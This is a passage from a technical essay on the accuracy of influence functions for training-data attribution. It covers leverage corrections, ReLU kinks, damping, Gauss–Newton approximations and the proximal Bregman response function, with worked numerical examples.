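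Averaging the curve over all possible samples, as Zhang's expected sensitivity function does, therefore restores convergence for the median but not for the maximum. It also fails when the curve converges to a wrong value without any randomness. Nasser's example is the size of a distribution's largest atom, the largest probability on any single value. A continuous population has no atoms, so moving a share $\varepsilon$ to $x$ creates one of size $\varepsilon$, and the influence function is 1 everywhere. In a sample without ties, each observation has probability $1/n$. Adding another distinct value lowers this to $1/(n+1)$, so the curve is $-1/n$ and converges to zero.

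Nasser also reports a result by Davies on the midpoint of the shortest interval that contains half the probability. For an idealised normal sample of evenly spaced quantiles, its sensitivity curve converges to four times its influence function.

### Large samples and large outliers

The average curve for the uniform maximum is $x(x/\theta)^n$ for $x$ up to $\theta$. Letting $n$ go to infinity and then $x$ approach $\theta$ gives 0, while taking the limits in the opposite order gives $\theta$. With $\theta = 1$ and $x = 0.999$, the average curve is 0.90 at $n = 100$ and 0.00005 at $n = 10{,}000$, so the sample size at which the limit becomes accurate depends on how close $x$ is to $\theta$.

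The order can matter even for a smooth and strictly convex loss that satisfies every condition of the proof. Take the values 2, 3, 5, 6, 9 again, each repeated equally often, with a query of 8 and the loss $\tfrac12(8-\theta)^2$. Adding a value that lies $t$ above the mean of 5 gives the sensitivity curve

$$\mathrm{SC}_{n+1} = -3t + \frac{t^2}{2(n+1)}.$$

For a fixed $t$, the squared term vanishes as the sample grows, and the curve approaches the influence function, $-3t$. If $t$ then goes to infinity, the influence function goes to minus infinity, so a distant outlier appears to reduce the query's loss without limit. For a fixed $n$, however, the squared term dominates as $t$ grows, so the curve turns positive past $t = 6(n+1)$ and goes to plus infinity. With only the five original values, adding the value 50 has an influence of −135, which predicts a lower loss, but the sensitivity curve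 is +33.75. The mean moves from 5 to 12.5, well past the query, and the loss rises from 4.5 to 10.125.

*γ-ABC* considers a similar question for an estimator designed to ignore extreme outliers. Its theorem holds the sample size $n$ fixed while the outlier goes to infinity, and bounds the sensitivity curve by a positive amount that shrinks roughly like $1/n$. The paper warns against merging this limit with the limit of large $n$, because several quantities in the proof depend on the sample. This is a practical difficulty for attribution because a larger training set usually contains more extreme examples, so $n$ and $t$ grow together.

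### Kinks in the loss

The median minimises the average of the absolute errors $|x_i - \theta|$. This loss is convex, so convexity is not enough to make the sensitivity curve converge. Strict convexity, which Koh and Liang assumed, is not enough either. A small quadratic penalty would make the absolute loss strictly convex, but the estimate would still move by a random amount. The convergence fails because the loss has a kink at $\theta = x_i$, where its slope jumps from −1 to 1.

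The convergence proof for M-estimators expresses the change in the gradients as a Hessian times a displacement. For the absolute loss, the Hessian is zero wherever it exists, and an observation's gradient changes only when $\theta$ passes that observation, when it jumps by 2. The added point contributes a gradient of size 1. Passing one observation therefore changes the sum of the gradients by more than the added point does, and the distance to the next observation is random.

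Over longer distances the kinks average out, which is why the median has an ordinary central limit theorem. Its typical error in a normal sample is about $1.25/\sqrt n$, a distance that contains some 50 observations when $n = 10{,}000$. *Asymptotics of constrained M-estimation under convexity* (Brunel, 2025) cites a general result that, for a convex loss, the estimator is asymptotically normal if the population's average loss is twice differentiable at its unique minimum, with a positive definite Hessian there, even if the individual losses have kinks. A sensitivity curve, however, depends on movements of order $1/n$, which span too few observations for the kinks to average out.

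Víšek (1996), in *Sensitivity Analysis of M-Estimates*, shows which kinks matter when one observation is deleted from a regression. The score is the derivative of the loss with respect to the residual, the difference between an observed value and the fitted one. If the score is continuous, then under regularity conditions the change in the coefficients, multiplied by the number of observations $n$, matches the influence formula up to an error that goes to zero as $n$ grows. In Víšek's experience, the approximation works from about twenty observations. However, the theorem covers each deletion separately and does not guarantee that the largest error over all $n$ deletions is small, which a ranking of all training examples would need.

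Víšek's result covers Huber's loss, which is quadratic for small residuals and linear for large ones. Its slope is continuous, but its second derivative drops from 1 to 0 where the two parts meet. When one observation's residual crosses that point, the average Hessian changes by only $1/n$, so the proof still holds. Convergence therefore does not require every example's Hessian to be continuous.

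For the absolute loss, whose score is discontinuous, Víšek finds an extra random term that does not vanish. The derivation assumes that the scores nearly balance at both the full and the reduced fit, which Víšek admits may sometimes be too optimistic in practice.

An invented data set of 12 points shows the instability. The points form a rough X, and the line with the smallest total absolute error has a slope of 1. Deleting one point that lies on this line changes the slope of the best line to −0.8. With all 12 points, the total error is 10.00 for the first line and 10.09 for the second. Deleting the point leaves the first total unchanged, because the point is on that line, but lowers the second to 8.99.

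The difference also appears in real data on engine knock. Deleting one of the 16 cases changes the coefficient of the air-to-fuel ratio from 2.471 to 1.500 with the absolute loss, but only from 1.785 to 1.639 with Huber's loss. The comparison is fair because this is also the case whose deletion changes Huber's estimate most.

### Kinks from ReLU

Many neural networks also contain kinks. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through an activation function, often ReLU, which returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. When a change in the weights moves a unit's sum for some training example across zero, the gradient of that example's loss generally jumps. In this respect, the network's loss resembles the absolute loss more than Huber's, whose gradient is continuous.

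A model with one ReLU unit shows how much the jumps can matter. It predicts $\max(0, x - b)$, where the threshold $b$ is the only parameter, and is trained with the loss $\tfrac12(y - \max(0, x-b))^2$. Suppose $x$ is uniform between −1 and 1, the true threshold is 0, and the noise in $y$ has a standard deviation of 0.1. Half of the examples lie above the threshold, and each contributes 1 to the Hessian, so the average Hessian is ½. Adding an example above the threshold with a residual of 0.1 should then move $b$ a distance of about $0.2/n$. An interval of this length contains 0.1 training examples on average, whatever $n$ is.

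Most additions therefore cross no kink, but the proportion that cross at least one does not fall as the training set grows. Each crossing changes the sum of the gradients by the crossed example's residual, which is typically about as large as the added example's gradient. If the noise level and residual are 1 instead of 0.1, the predicted movement crosses one kink on average. So the sensitivity curve of this small model stays partly random in the limit, like the median's.

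The kinks do less damage here than for the median, because most of this model's curvature comes from the smooth parts of the loss. The median's curvature comes entirely from kinks, which is why its sample Hessian is useless. The jumps also shrink as the fit improves, because an example with no residual has no jump. A deep network has many more units at which an example can cross zero, but it often fits its training examples closely, and the calculation for one unit does not show which effect is larger. Smooth activation functions such as GELU remove the kinks, but a sharp bend acts much like a kink until the training set is large enough that one example moves the weights only a small part of the way across it.

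## When the number of parameters grows with the data

The convergence proof for M-estimators holds the number of parameters $p$ fixed while the number of observations $n$ grows, but developers of neural networks usually enlarge the model along with the training set. Statisticians study that case in the proportional regime, where $n$ and $p$ both go to infinity and the ratio $p/n$ stays fixed. In this regime, convergence fails even for ordinary least squares, whose loss is smooth and convex.

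### Leverage in least squares

Linear regression predicts a target $y_i$ from a list $x_i$ of $p$ inputs as $x_i^\top\theta$, and chooses $\theta$ to minimise the sum of the losses $\tfrac12(y_i - x_i^\top\theta)^2$. The Hessian of this sum is $A = \sum_j x_j x_j^\top$, whatever the parameters are. Let $r_i = y_i - x_i^\top\hat\theta$ be the residual of example $i$. The influence formula predicts that deleting the example moves the parameters by $-A^{-1}x_i r_i$. The actual movement is

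$$\hat\theta_{-i} - \hat\theta = -\frac{A^{-1}x_i\,r_i}{1-h_i}, \qquad h_i = x_i^\top A^{-1}x_i.$$

The number $h_i$ is the example's leverage, which lies between 0 and 1. If $y_i$ rises by 1, the fitted value at $x_i$ rises by $h_i$. *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals* (Geertsema and Geertsema, 2026) traces this deletion formula to a 1982 book by Cook and Weisberg.

The denominator corrects for the fact that fitting pulls the model's prediction for each training example towards its target. This makes the example's residual $r_i$ smaller in magnitude than the error $e_i$ the model would make if trained without it. The two are related by $r_i = (1-h_i)\,e_i$, which *Unbiased Regression-Adjusted Estimation of Average Treatment Effects in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2025) states for both least squares and its penalised version. For example, taking the mean of 2, 3,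 5, 6, 9 is a regression with a single constant input, in which each value has leverage 1/5. The value 9 has residual 4, so the influence formula predicts that deleting it lowers the mean by 4/5 = 0.8. Dividing by 1 − 1/5 gives 1, the true drop from 5 to 4.

The leverages sum to $p$, so their average is $p/n$. With $n = 100$ and $p = 50$, the average is 0.5, and a typical deletion effect is about twice the influence estimate. With $p = 90$, the effect is about ten times the estimate. More data does not reduce this factor if the number of parameters grows in proportion. With 10,000 examples and 9,000 parameters, it is still about ten.

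Adding a new example requires the opposite correction. If the current model's error on it is $e$, the influence formula predicts that the fit will move by $A^{-1}x\,e$. The actual movement is $1-h$ times that, where $h$ is the example's leverage once it is in the sample. With 100 observations and 50 parameters, adding an example therefore moves the fit about half as far as predicted, and with 90 parameters about a tenth as far. For random Gaussian inputs, the ratio of the sensitivity curve to the empirical influence function approaches $1 - p/n$ instead of 1.

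Adding an example and deleting it produce the same change in opposite directions. The derivative at the sample without the example overestimates the size of that change, and the derivative at the sample with it underestimates it. The first derivative is $1/(1-h)^2$ times the second, where $h$ is the example's leverage. This factor is 4 at a leverage of 0.5 and 100 at 0.9.

The fixed-dimension proof relies on the added example's gradient at the new minimum approaching its gradient at the old one. Here the new fit removes a share $h$ of the example's error however large $n$ is, so the two gradients do not converge. Each parameter changes very little, but thousands of these small changes add up in the direction of $x$. For the prediction on an independent query, the sensitivity curve and the derivative both grow like $\sqrt n$, and the difference between them also grows.

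### One Newton step

With other losses the Hessian changes with the parameters, and there is no exact deletion formula. Statisticians approximate the deletion with one step of Newton's method, which jumps to the minimum of a quadratic approximation of the loss. The step starts from the full-data minimum $\hat\theta$, where all the gradients, including that of any penalty, sum to zero. Without example $i$, the total gradient there is $-g_i$ and the Hessian is $A - A_i$, where $g_i$ and $A_i$ are the example's own gradient and Hessian. The step gives

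$$\hat\theta_{-i} \approx \hat\theta + (A - A_i)^{-1} g_i.$$

The influence formula uses $A^{-1}$ here, so it ignores the curvature that leaves with the example.

In a generalised linear model, such as logistic regression, the loss depends on the parameters only through $x_i^\top\theta$. If $\ell_i''$ is its second derivative with respect to that number, then $A_i = \ell_i''\,x_i x_i^\top$, a matrix of rank one. The Sherman–Morrison identity for inverting a matrix after a rank-one change then gives the approximate leave-one-out formula,

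$$\hat\theta_{-i} \approx \hat\theta + \frac{A^{-1}g_i}{1-h_i}, \qquad h_i = \ell_i''\,x_i^\top A^{-1}x_i.$$

One inverse Hessian serves for all $n$ deletions, and for squared error the formula is exact.

Zou, Auddy and colleagues (2025), in *Newfluence*, proved that in the proportional regime the influence estimate of a query's change in loss is $1-h_i$ times the true change. This relation has an error of order $1/n$, ignoring logarithms, while the change itself can be of order $1/\sqrt n$. Their estimator, also called Newfluence, evaluates the query's loss at the corrected parameters. They tested it on simulated logistic regressions with a weak penalty and twice as many parameters as examples. The leverages summed to $0.344p$, so the average leverage was 0.69 and a typical deletion effect was about three times its influence estimate.

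*Accelerating Conformal Prediction via Approximate Leave-One-Out* (Cong and Liu, 2026) bounds the error of the corrected formula for the prediction on a new query. Across all $n$ deletions, the error is at most of order $1/\sqrt p$, again ignoring logarithms. That is enough to compute prediction intervals quickly, which is the paper's purpose. It is too weak for attribution, because deleting one example in this setting changes the prediction on an independent query by only about $1/\sqrt p$. The result of Zou and colleagues is more useful for attribution.

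### Why rankings can survive

In the same simulations, Zou and colleagues ranked the training examples by their estimated effect on each query and compared these rankings with those from actual refitting, using Kendall's $\tau$, a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders. Newfluence scored between 0.99 and 1.00. Plain influence scored 0.88, so it ordered about 94% of pairs of examples correctly, even though its estimates were typically too small by a factor of three.

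If every example had the same leverage, the influence estimates would all be wrong by the same factor, but their ranking would be correct. Geertsema and Geertsema point out that rank correlations cannot detect errors of scale. This limitation applies to the linear datamodeling score, a common test of attribution methods that correlates the ranks of predicted and actual outputs over random training subsets.

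Random data tends to produce similar leverages. For Gaussian inputs with $n = 100$ and $p = 90$, the leverages have a standard deviation of about 0.04. Within one standard deviation of the average leverage, the correction factor $1/(1-h)$ ranges from about 7 to 17, which is enough to change a ranking. With $n = 10{,}000$ and $p = 9{,}000$, it ranges only from 9.6 to 10.4.

For other convex losses, Bellec (2025), in *Simultaneous analysis of approximate leave-one-out cross-validation and mean-field inference I*, shows that with Gaussian inputs the correction factor is close to $1 + \gamma\,\ell_i''$, with the same $\gamma$ for every example. In logistic regression, $\ell_i''$ is 1/4 for an example with a predicted probability of 1/2 and nearly 0 for one with a predicted probability near 0 or 1. Plain influence therefore most underestimates the effect of examples with probabilities near 1/2,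 which probably accounts for much of the lost rank correlation.

Real data is less regular, and examples with unusual inputs can have far higher leverage than the rest. Suppose one example has an estimated effect of 3 and a leverage of 0.2, and another has an estimated effect of 1 and a leverage of 0.9. The corrected effects are 3.75 and 10, so the order reverses.

### Models that fit every training example exactly

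When $p \ge n$ and the inputs are linearly independent, least squares fits every training target exactly. All residuals are zero, so the loss gradient at each training point is zero and the influence formula gives zero for every example. The leverages are also all 1, so the corrected formula becomes 0/0.

Deleting an example can still change predictions. For example, a linear model with two parameters might be trained on the input $(1, 0)$ with target 1 and the input $(1, 1)$ with target 3. The only exact fit is $\theta = (1, 2)$, which predicts 2 for the query $(0, 1)$. Without the second example, many exact fits exist. Gradient descent starting from zero finds the one with the smallest parameters, $\theta = (1, 0)$, which predicts 0. Deleting the second example therefore changes the prediction from 2 to 0, even though the example's influence is zero.

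The derivative is correctly zero, because halving the weight of an example that the model fits exactly changes nothing. The same parameters still give zero loss. The prediction jumps only when the weight reaches zero. Geertsema and Geertsema give an identity for squared error in which an example's influence on a prediction equals the prediction's response to that example's target, multiplied by the residual. In the small model, raising the second target by 1 raises the query's prediction by 1, but the residual is zero, so the influence is zero too. They call this "interpolation collapse".

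A ridge penalty, which adds $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ to the total loss, lowers every leverage and removes the 0/0. With $\lambda = 0.01$, deleting the second example changes the query's prediction by −1.97. The influence formula gives −0.019, about a hundredth of that. Dividing this estimate by the example's $1-h$, which is 0.0098, corrects it to −1.97. As $\lambda$ goes to zero, the residual and $1-h$ shrink in proportion to it, so the corrected estimate stays accurate while the uncorrected one goes to zero.

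The penalty also turns the jump into a steep slope. The prediction is 1.97 with the second example at full weight, 1.95 at half weight, and still 1.00 at a hundredth of the weight. Removing the last hundredth therefore accounts for half of the effect, and a derivative taken at full weight does not reflect that drop.

A stronger penalty makes the plain formula agree with refitting again. When Zou and colleagues raised $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 10, the average leverage fell from 0.69 to about 0.05, and plain influence then ranked the examples perfectly. The relevant ratio is therefore the sum of the leverages, often called the effective number of parameters, divided by $n$. A model with more parameters than examples can have a low ratio if its penalty is strong enough, but that penalty also changes what the model learns.

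Derivatives can also work in large models when the change is small. Geertsema and Geertsema trained a network with about 41,000 parameters on 2,000 images of handwritten digits, then moved between 1% and 30% of one image's label to another class. The derivative with respect to the label predicted the refitted outputs with a median $R^2$ of 0.92. However, they started each refit from the trained weights, and partially changing a label is a much easier test than deleting an image.

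### Rescaled influence functions

Data cleaning and attribution often concern groups of examples. A Newton step needs a new inverse Hessian for each group, and the group's estimated effect is no longer the sum of the effects of single examples. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) preserves additivity by computing the one-example Newton step for each member of the group and adding the results. In a generalised linear model, this means dividing each influence estimate by $1-h_i$ before adding.

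The experiments compared plain and rescaled influence functions on five image, sound and email classification tasks, using logistic regression with a mild penalty. The ratio of parameters to examples ran from 0.21 for telling cats from dogs to 1.14 for telling dogs from fish. Each experiment deleted between 0.1% and 5% of the training set, refitted the model, and measured the change in test predictions, test loss and training loss. Plain influence functions usually underestimated the change. The rescaled version agreed closely with refitting in nearly every case, with some visible errors on the sound data.

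On film reviews, Rubinstein and Hopkins found that both versions were accurate when examples far outnumbered the 512 parameters, and that plain influence got worse as they cut the training set. On images of dogs and fish, plain influence was accurate only under a strong penalty. They also added mislabelled test images to a training set of cars and trucks and estimated how removing each one would change the model's output on that same image. Plain influence tended to underestimate this change, so a search for harmful examples could miss some of them.

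This work helps explain a finding in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) that influence estimates were usually too small but correlated well with the true effects. The factor $1/(1-h_i)$ is never below 1, so plain influence underestimates the effects, but its estimates still correlate with them when the factors are similar. In the cat and dog data, the factors were not similar enough. The relation between estimated and true effects depended on how the deleted group was chosen, and plain influence even ranked the groups in the wrong order, while the rescaled version stayed accurate.

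The theory behind rescaling covers larger groups than earlier guarantees for plain influence. For least squares with Gaussian inputs, the rescaled estimate stays close to the full Newton step as long as the group is much smaller than $n/\sqrt p$. An earlier guarantee for plain influence required groups smaller than about $n/p^2$. For the cat and dog data, ignoring constants and logarithms, the limit is about 210 examples with rescaling and less than one example without it.

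The guarantee assumes that different examples are nearly unrelated, and duplicates violate this assumption. If two identical examples each have leverage 0.4 in a least-squares fit, deleting both has $1/(1-0.8) = 5$ times the effect that plain influence predicts. Rescaling multiplies the prediction by only $1/(1-0.4) \approx 1.7$, because it corrects for each deletion as if the other copy remained.

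### Exact asymptotics and their assumptions

In the proportional regime, the distribution of effects across the training set converges, even though the effect of one example depends on all the others and does not converge to a fixed function of that example. *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation* (Cui, 2026) derives the limiting distribution for convex losses with a ridge penalty and Gaussian inputs. Cui measures an example's effect as $n$ times the squared distance the parameters move when the example is deleted. This quantity stays of order 1, so the parameters move by about $1/\sqrt n$, compared with about $1/n$ when the number of parameters is fixed.

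For squared error, the limiting distribution of the effects is that of a constant times a squared standard normal variable. Half of the examples have less than 0.46 times the average effect, and 5% have more than 3.8 times the average. The constant is proportional to the model's mean squared test error, so at a given $p/n$ and penalty, a more accurate model has smaller effects throughout the distribution. For logistic regression the distribution has no such simple form, but the theory agreed well with a simulation of 8,000 examples and 4,000 parameters, in which examples near the decision boundary had the largest effects on average. These results describe how effects are distributed over a training set, but an attribution method still has to determine each example's effect.

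The theorems of Zou, Cong, Cui and their colleagues all assume a convex loss and a strongly convex penalty, which together guarantee a single minimum, but a deep network's loss has many minima and flat directions. The theorems also assume Gaussian inputs. *A Central Limit Theorem for Regularized M-Estimators* (Louart, 2026) allows a broad class of independent inputs that need not share a distribution, but it requires the second derivative of the loss to stay above a positive constant. This excludes the logistic loss, whose second derivative goes to zero as predictions become more confident.

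Another assumption is that the regression's inputs do not depend on the training examples. A network's last layer resembles a logistic regression, but its inputs are features that the earlier layers learned from the same data, so deleting an example changes the features too. Rubinstein and Hopkins avoid this by keeping the features fixed. Cui also keeps them fixed, in experiments on digits and chest X-rays, by learning them from separate data. Using the single number $h_i$ also relies on each example adding a rank-one term to the Hessian. A network's own curvature adds more terms, so the Newton step may need a separate large matrix inversion for each example.

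*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (Tong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) analyzes TRAK, an attribution method that replaces the trained network with a model that is linear in the parameters and then applies the approximate leave-one-out formula. The paper's theorems allow nonlinear models, including networks with one hidden layer, but the main ones require fewer parameters than examples and a well-conditioned Hessian. Under these conditions, the leave-one-out step adds negligible error, but replacing the network with a linear model adds an error as large as the influence itself.

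A simulated three-class problem with 200 parameters shows both results. The true effect of deleting an example on the model's output for that example was mostly between 0.11 and 0.61. The linear replacement gave values between 0.18 and 1.09, and the leave-one-out formula reproduced those almost exactly. The formula corrected for leverage in the linear model, but the linear model itself was wrong by a factor of about 1.7. Large effects still stood out from small ones. TRAK omits the denominator $1-h_i$ because it made little difference in tests. A rank-based test would also show little difference if the leverages were similar.

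## Several minima, flat directions and damping

A deep network's loss is not convex, which can break the convergence proof in two ways. The loss can have several separate minima, each with an invertible Hessian. It can also have flat directions, along which the weights can change without changing the loss, in which case the Hessian has no inverse.

The influence formula still holds when the loss has several minima. It is derived only from the gradients and the Hessian at the trained weights, so it gives the correct rate at which that minimum moves when an example gains weight. It fails only if changing one example's weight makes training end at a different minimum. Li, Li and Chen (2025), in *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution*, call such a jump a "basin hop" and consider influence functions unreliable for deep networks because local gradients cannot predict it. How much these jumps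 matter depends on how often they happen, and a model with one parameter can show this dependence exactly.

### A loss with two minima

Suppose that each observation $z$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and that the loss is

$$L(z,\theta) = (\theta^2-1)^2 - hz\theta,$$

with $h = 1$ in the numbers below. If the observations have mean $m$, the average loss is $(\theta^2-1)^2 - hm\theta$. It has one minimum near −1 and one near +1, and the lower of the two is on the same side of zero as $m$. Let the estimate be the global minimum. When $m = 0$ the two minima are equally deep, so the estimator needs a rule for ties. Here it chooses the positive one.

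The rule matters because one added observation changes the sum of the observations by only 1, so the estimate can change sign only through a tie. When $n$ is even, adding $z = -1$ makes the estimate jump from +1 to about −1 if the old sum is zero. Otherwise the old sum is at least 2 in absolute value, and the estimate keeps its sign. The chance of a zero sum is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi n)}$, which is 8% for $n = 100$ and 0.8% for $n = 10{,}000$. When $n$ is odd, adding −1 never causes a jump under this rule, but adding +1 does when the old sum is −1.

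Without a jump, the convergence proof applies. The Hessian near either minimum is about 8, and the sensitivity curve of the parameter approaches $hz/8$, or −0.125 for the added −1. With a jump, the curve is about $-2(n+1)$, which is −202 for $n = 100$ and −20,002 for $n = 10{,}000$. The chance of a jump shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, so the curve converges in probability to the influence function. But the scaled size of a jump grows like $n$, so jumps contribute about $-1.6\sqrt n$ to the mean of the curve, which goes to minus infinity along even $n$.

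With probability 1, it does not converge. A running sum of fair ±1 steps returns to zero infinitely often, so as one data set keeps growing, the jumps become rarer but never stop.

The formula is therefore accurate for most data sets and badly wrong for a few. With 100 observations and the query $q = +1$, it predicts that adding a −1 raises the query's loss by about 0.001. This prediction is close in 92% of samples, but in the other 8% the loss rises by 2.

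How often the curve jumps also depends on how training selects a minimum. In this example, gradient descent with small steps from $\theta = 0.5$ always reaches the positive minimum, because the slope there is $-1.5 - m$, which is negative for every possible sample. The curve therefore always converges. From a start at 0, gradient descent moves in the direction given by the sign of $m$, so the jumps return. A deep network's loss has far more boundaries between minima, and this calculation does not show how often one example pushes training across one of them. Some jumps would not matter, because the two minima give the same predictions. This happens, for example, when two hidden units swap all their weights.

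### Flat directions and the pseudoinverse

The smallest network with a flat direction predicts the product $ab$ of two weights. Doubling $a$ and halving $b$ changes nothing, so for the values 2, 3, 5, 6, 9 with squared error, every point on the curve $ab = 5$ is a minimum. At $a = 5$, $b = 1$ the Hessian is

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 5 \\ 5 & 25 \end{pmatrix},$$

whose determinant is zero. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) notes that with a singular Hessian the weights may have no unique response to a change in the data.

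One way to handle flat directions is to use a pseudoinverse, which inverts the Hessian in the directions where the loss curves and returns zero in the flat ones. In the example, all curvature lies along $v = (1, 5)$. The query 8 has gradient $-3v$ and the training value 9 has gradient $-4v$, so the pseudoinverse gives a score of 12, the same as in the single-parameter model. The flat direction doesn't affect the score because no example's gradient has a component along it. The same is true of flat directions produced by any symmetry that leaves all predictions unchanged.

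Flat directions are a more serious problem when the average loss is constant along a valley only because changes in the losses on individual examples cancel out. Extra weight on one example then tilts the valley floor, and the minimum can move a long way however small the weight is. No derivative exists in that case, but the problem doesn't show up in a calculation with the pseudoinverse, which ignores the flat direction.

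Large networks also rarely have a clear division between flat and curved directions. Li and colleagues found that, for the features of the image classifier ResNet-18, the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix is more than 100,000 times the smallest. A pseudoinverse needs a cutoff below which eigenvalues count as zero, and an eigenvalue just above the cutoff has a very large inverse.

### How damping changes a score

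Damping adds a positive constant $\lambda$ to every eigenvalue, so it needs no cutoff. In a direction with curvature $c$, it replaces the factor $1/c$ with $1/(c+\lambda)$. This barely changes the contribution of sharply curved directions, halves it where the curvature is $\lambda$, and reduces it by more than half in flatter directions.

Suppose the Hessian is diagonal with entries 1 and 0.01, and the query gradient is (1, 0.1). Training example A has gradient (2, 0), and B has gradient (0, 0.5). Their scores are:

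| Damping $\lambda$ | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 5.00 |
| 0.001 | 2.00 | 4.55 |
| 0.01 | 1.98 | 2.50 |
| 0.1 | 1.82 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.05 |

B matters more than A without damping, but A matters more once the damping exceeds about 0.015. If the smaller eigenvalue were exactly zero, B's score would be $0.05/\lambda$, which grows without bound as the damping shrinks, while the pseudoinverse would give zero. The score's meaning therefore depends on $\lambda$. With very strong damping, the ranking is the same as ranking by the plain product of the two gradients. *Steering by Influence* (2026) uses this limit to see what the curvature correction adds.

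Damping also makes the score depend on where in a valley the weights lie. In the product network with $\lambda = 10$, the training value 9 has a score of 8.7 at $a = 5$, $b = 1$ but only 6 at $a = b = \sqrt5$, although the two networks make identical predictions.

Heavier damping is numerically convenient but can remove information. In *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) split the computation into high- and low-curvature directions and found that the low-curvature part was essential for good scores. They also point out that stopping an iterative solver early acts as additional damping, mostly in the low-curvature directions.

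### The Gauss–Newton matrix

A small amount of damping does not help if the Hessian has negative eigenvalues, as it often does before training has finished. At $a = b = 2.5$, the product network predicts 6.25, which is above the mean of 5, and its Hessian has eigenvalues 13.75 and −1.25. Damping of 0.001 leaves the second eigenvalue negative, so the formula moves the weights the wrong way along its eigenvector. Damping of 1.25 makes the matrix singular.

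The negative eigenvalue comes from the curvature of the network itself. By the chain rule, the Hessian is a sum of two parts:

$$H = \underbrace{\frac1n\sum_i J_i^\top H_{y,i}\,J_i}_{G} \;+\; \frac1n\sum_i\sum_k \frac{\partial L_i}{\partial y_k}\,\nabla_\theta^2 f_k(x_i,\theta).$$

Here $f_k(x_i,\theta)$ is the network's $k$-th output $y_k$ on example $i$. The matrix $J_i$ contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, and $H_{y,i}$ is the Hessian of the loss with respect to the outputs. The Gauss–Newton matrix $G$ keeps only the first part. $G$ has no negative eigenvalues if the loss is convex in the outputs, as squared error and cross-entropy are. The discarded part is small when the network fits its training examples well, because the derivatives $\partial L_i/\partial y_k$ are then small.

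In the product network, $G$ has eigenvalues 12.5 and 0, and any positive damping makes it invertible. Most attribution work on deep networks now uses both changes together:

$$S_\lambda(z,q) = \nabla_\theta L(q,\theta^s)^\top\,(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta^s),$$

where $\theta^s$ are the weights at which training stopped, whether or not they are a minimum.

### What the damped score approximates

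After these substitutions, the formula no longer describes ordinary retraining. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, worked out what it does describe. They started from retraining without one example and changed the procedure step by step until they reached the computed score. The steps produce five differences:

- The warm-start gap separates retraining from the original initial weights and retraining from the trained weights. With several minima, the two can end in different places.
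- The proximity gap is the effect of penalising the distance from the trained weights by $\tfrac\lambda2\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2$, which is what damping amounts to.
- The non-convergence gap arises because further training changes an unfinished network even if no example leaves.
- The linearisation error comes from using a derivative for a finite change.
- The solver error comes from computing the inverse only approximately.

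To remove the effect of further training, Bae and colleagues replaced the training loss by one for which $\theta^s$ is already optimal. Their proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF, gives the weights that minimise

$$\frac1n\sum_i D_i\big(f(x_i,\theta),\,f(x_i,\theta^s)\big) \;-\; \varepsilon\,L(z,\theta) \;+\; \frac\lambda2\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2 .$$

The Bregman divergence $D_i$ is the loss on example $i$ minus its linear approximation at the old output. It is zero at the old output and never negative. For squared error, it is half the squared distance between the new and old predictions, so the old predictions replace the training targets. The second term pushes the network away from fitting $z$, and deleting $z$ corresponds to $\varepsilon = 1/n$.

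At $\theta^s$, the divergence has zero gradient with respect to the outputs, so the part of the Hessian that Gauss–Newton discards is zero and the full Hessian of this objective is $G + \lambda I$. The damped score is therefore the exact derivative of the PBRF. Other minima and flat directions do not affect this result, because at $\varepsilon = 0$ the distance penalty makes $\theta^s$ the only minimum.

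Estimating the mean of 2, 3, 5, 6 and 9 shows why unfinished training needs this treatment. Suppose training stops at 4 instead of reaching the mean, 5. Deleting the 9 and training to the end also gives 4, the mean of the other four values, so comparing the two estimates wrongly suggests that the 9 has no effect. The influence formula at 4 predicts a shift of −1, which is the difference between finishing without the 9 (at 4) and with it (at 5). The PBRF without a distance penalty gives −1.25, because it takes a finite step instead of a derivative.

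Bae and colleagues measured each difference as the average distance between two networks' outputs on the training set. A selection of their results:

| Model and data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearisation | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, cancer data | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Two-hidden-layer network, FashionMNIST | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
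| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Small transformer, Penn Treebank | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

Deleting one of 6,000 digit images should hardly change a network's outputs, so distances of four or five units mostly reflect different training paths. Because the effect of the deletion is so small, the linearisation error would also be small in absolute terms, even if the derivative predicted the finite change poorly.

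The correlations are better evidence. For ResNet-20 on the digits, the predicted changes in test loss had a correlation of 0.09 with retraining from the original initial weights, 0.02 with retraining from the trained weights and 0.81 with the PBRF. For a simpler network with two hidden layers, the figures were −0.55, 0.22 and 0.98. Across five networks, the rank correlations with the PBRF ranged from 0.52 to 0.99. Each experiment deleted only 20 examples, so a correlation must exceed about 0.44 in size to be distinguishable from zero at the 5% level. The correlations with the PBRF are above that threshold, but most of those with retraining are too noisy to interpret individually.

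A separate test supports the explanation based on unfinished training. Bae and colleagues trained further from the same weights twice, once with the full data and once without the example, and compared the difference between the two results with the influence estimates. The correlation rose from 0.05 to 0.69 on FashionMNIST and from 0.21 to 0.73 on the digits.

They concluded that influence functions in neural networks accurately estimate the PBRF rather than the effect of retraining, and are not "fragile", as earlier work had called them. The PBRF may be good enough for finding mislabelled examples. But a company that wants to know how its model would have turned out without a certain publisher's texts needs to know the effect of retraining, and agreement with the PBRF does not show that the score predicts it. Some agreement is also to be expected, because the score is the derivative of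 the PBRF.

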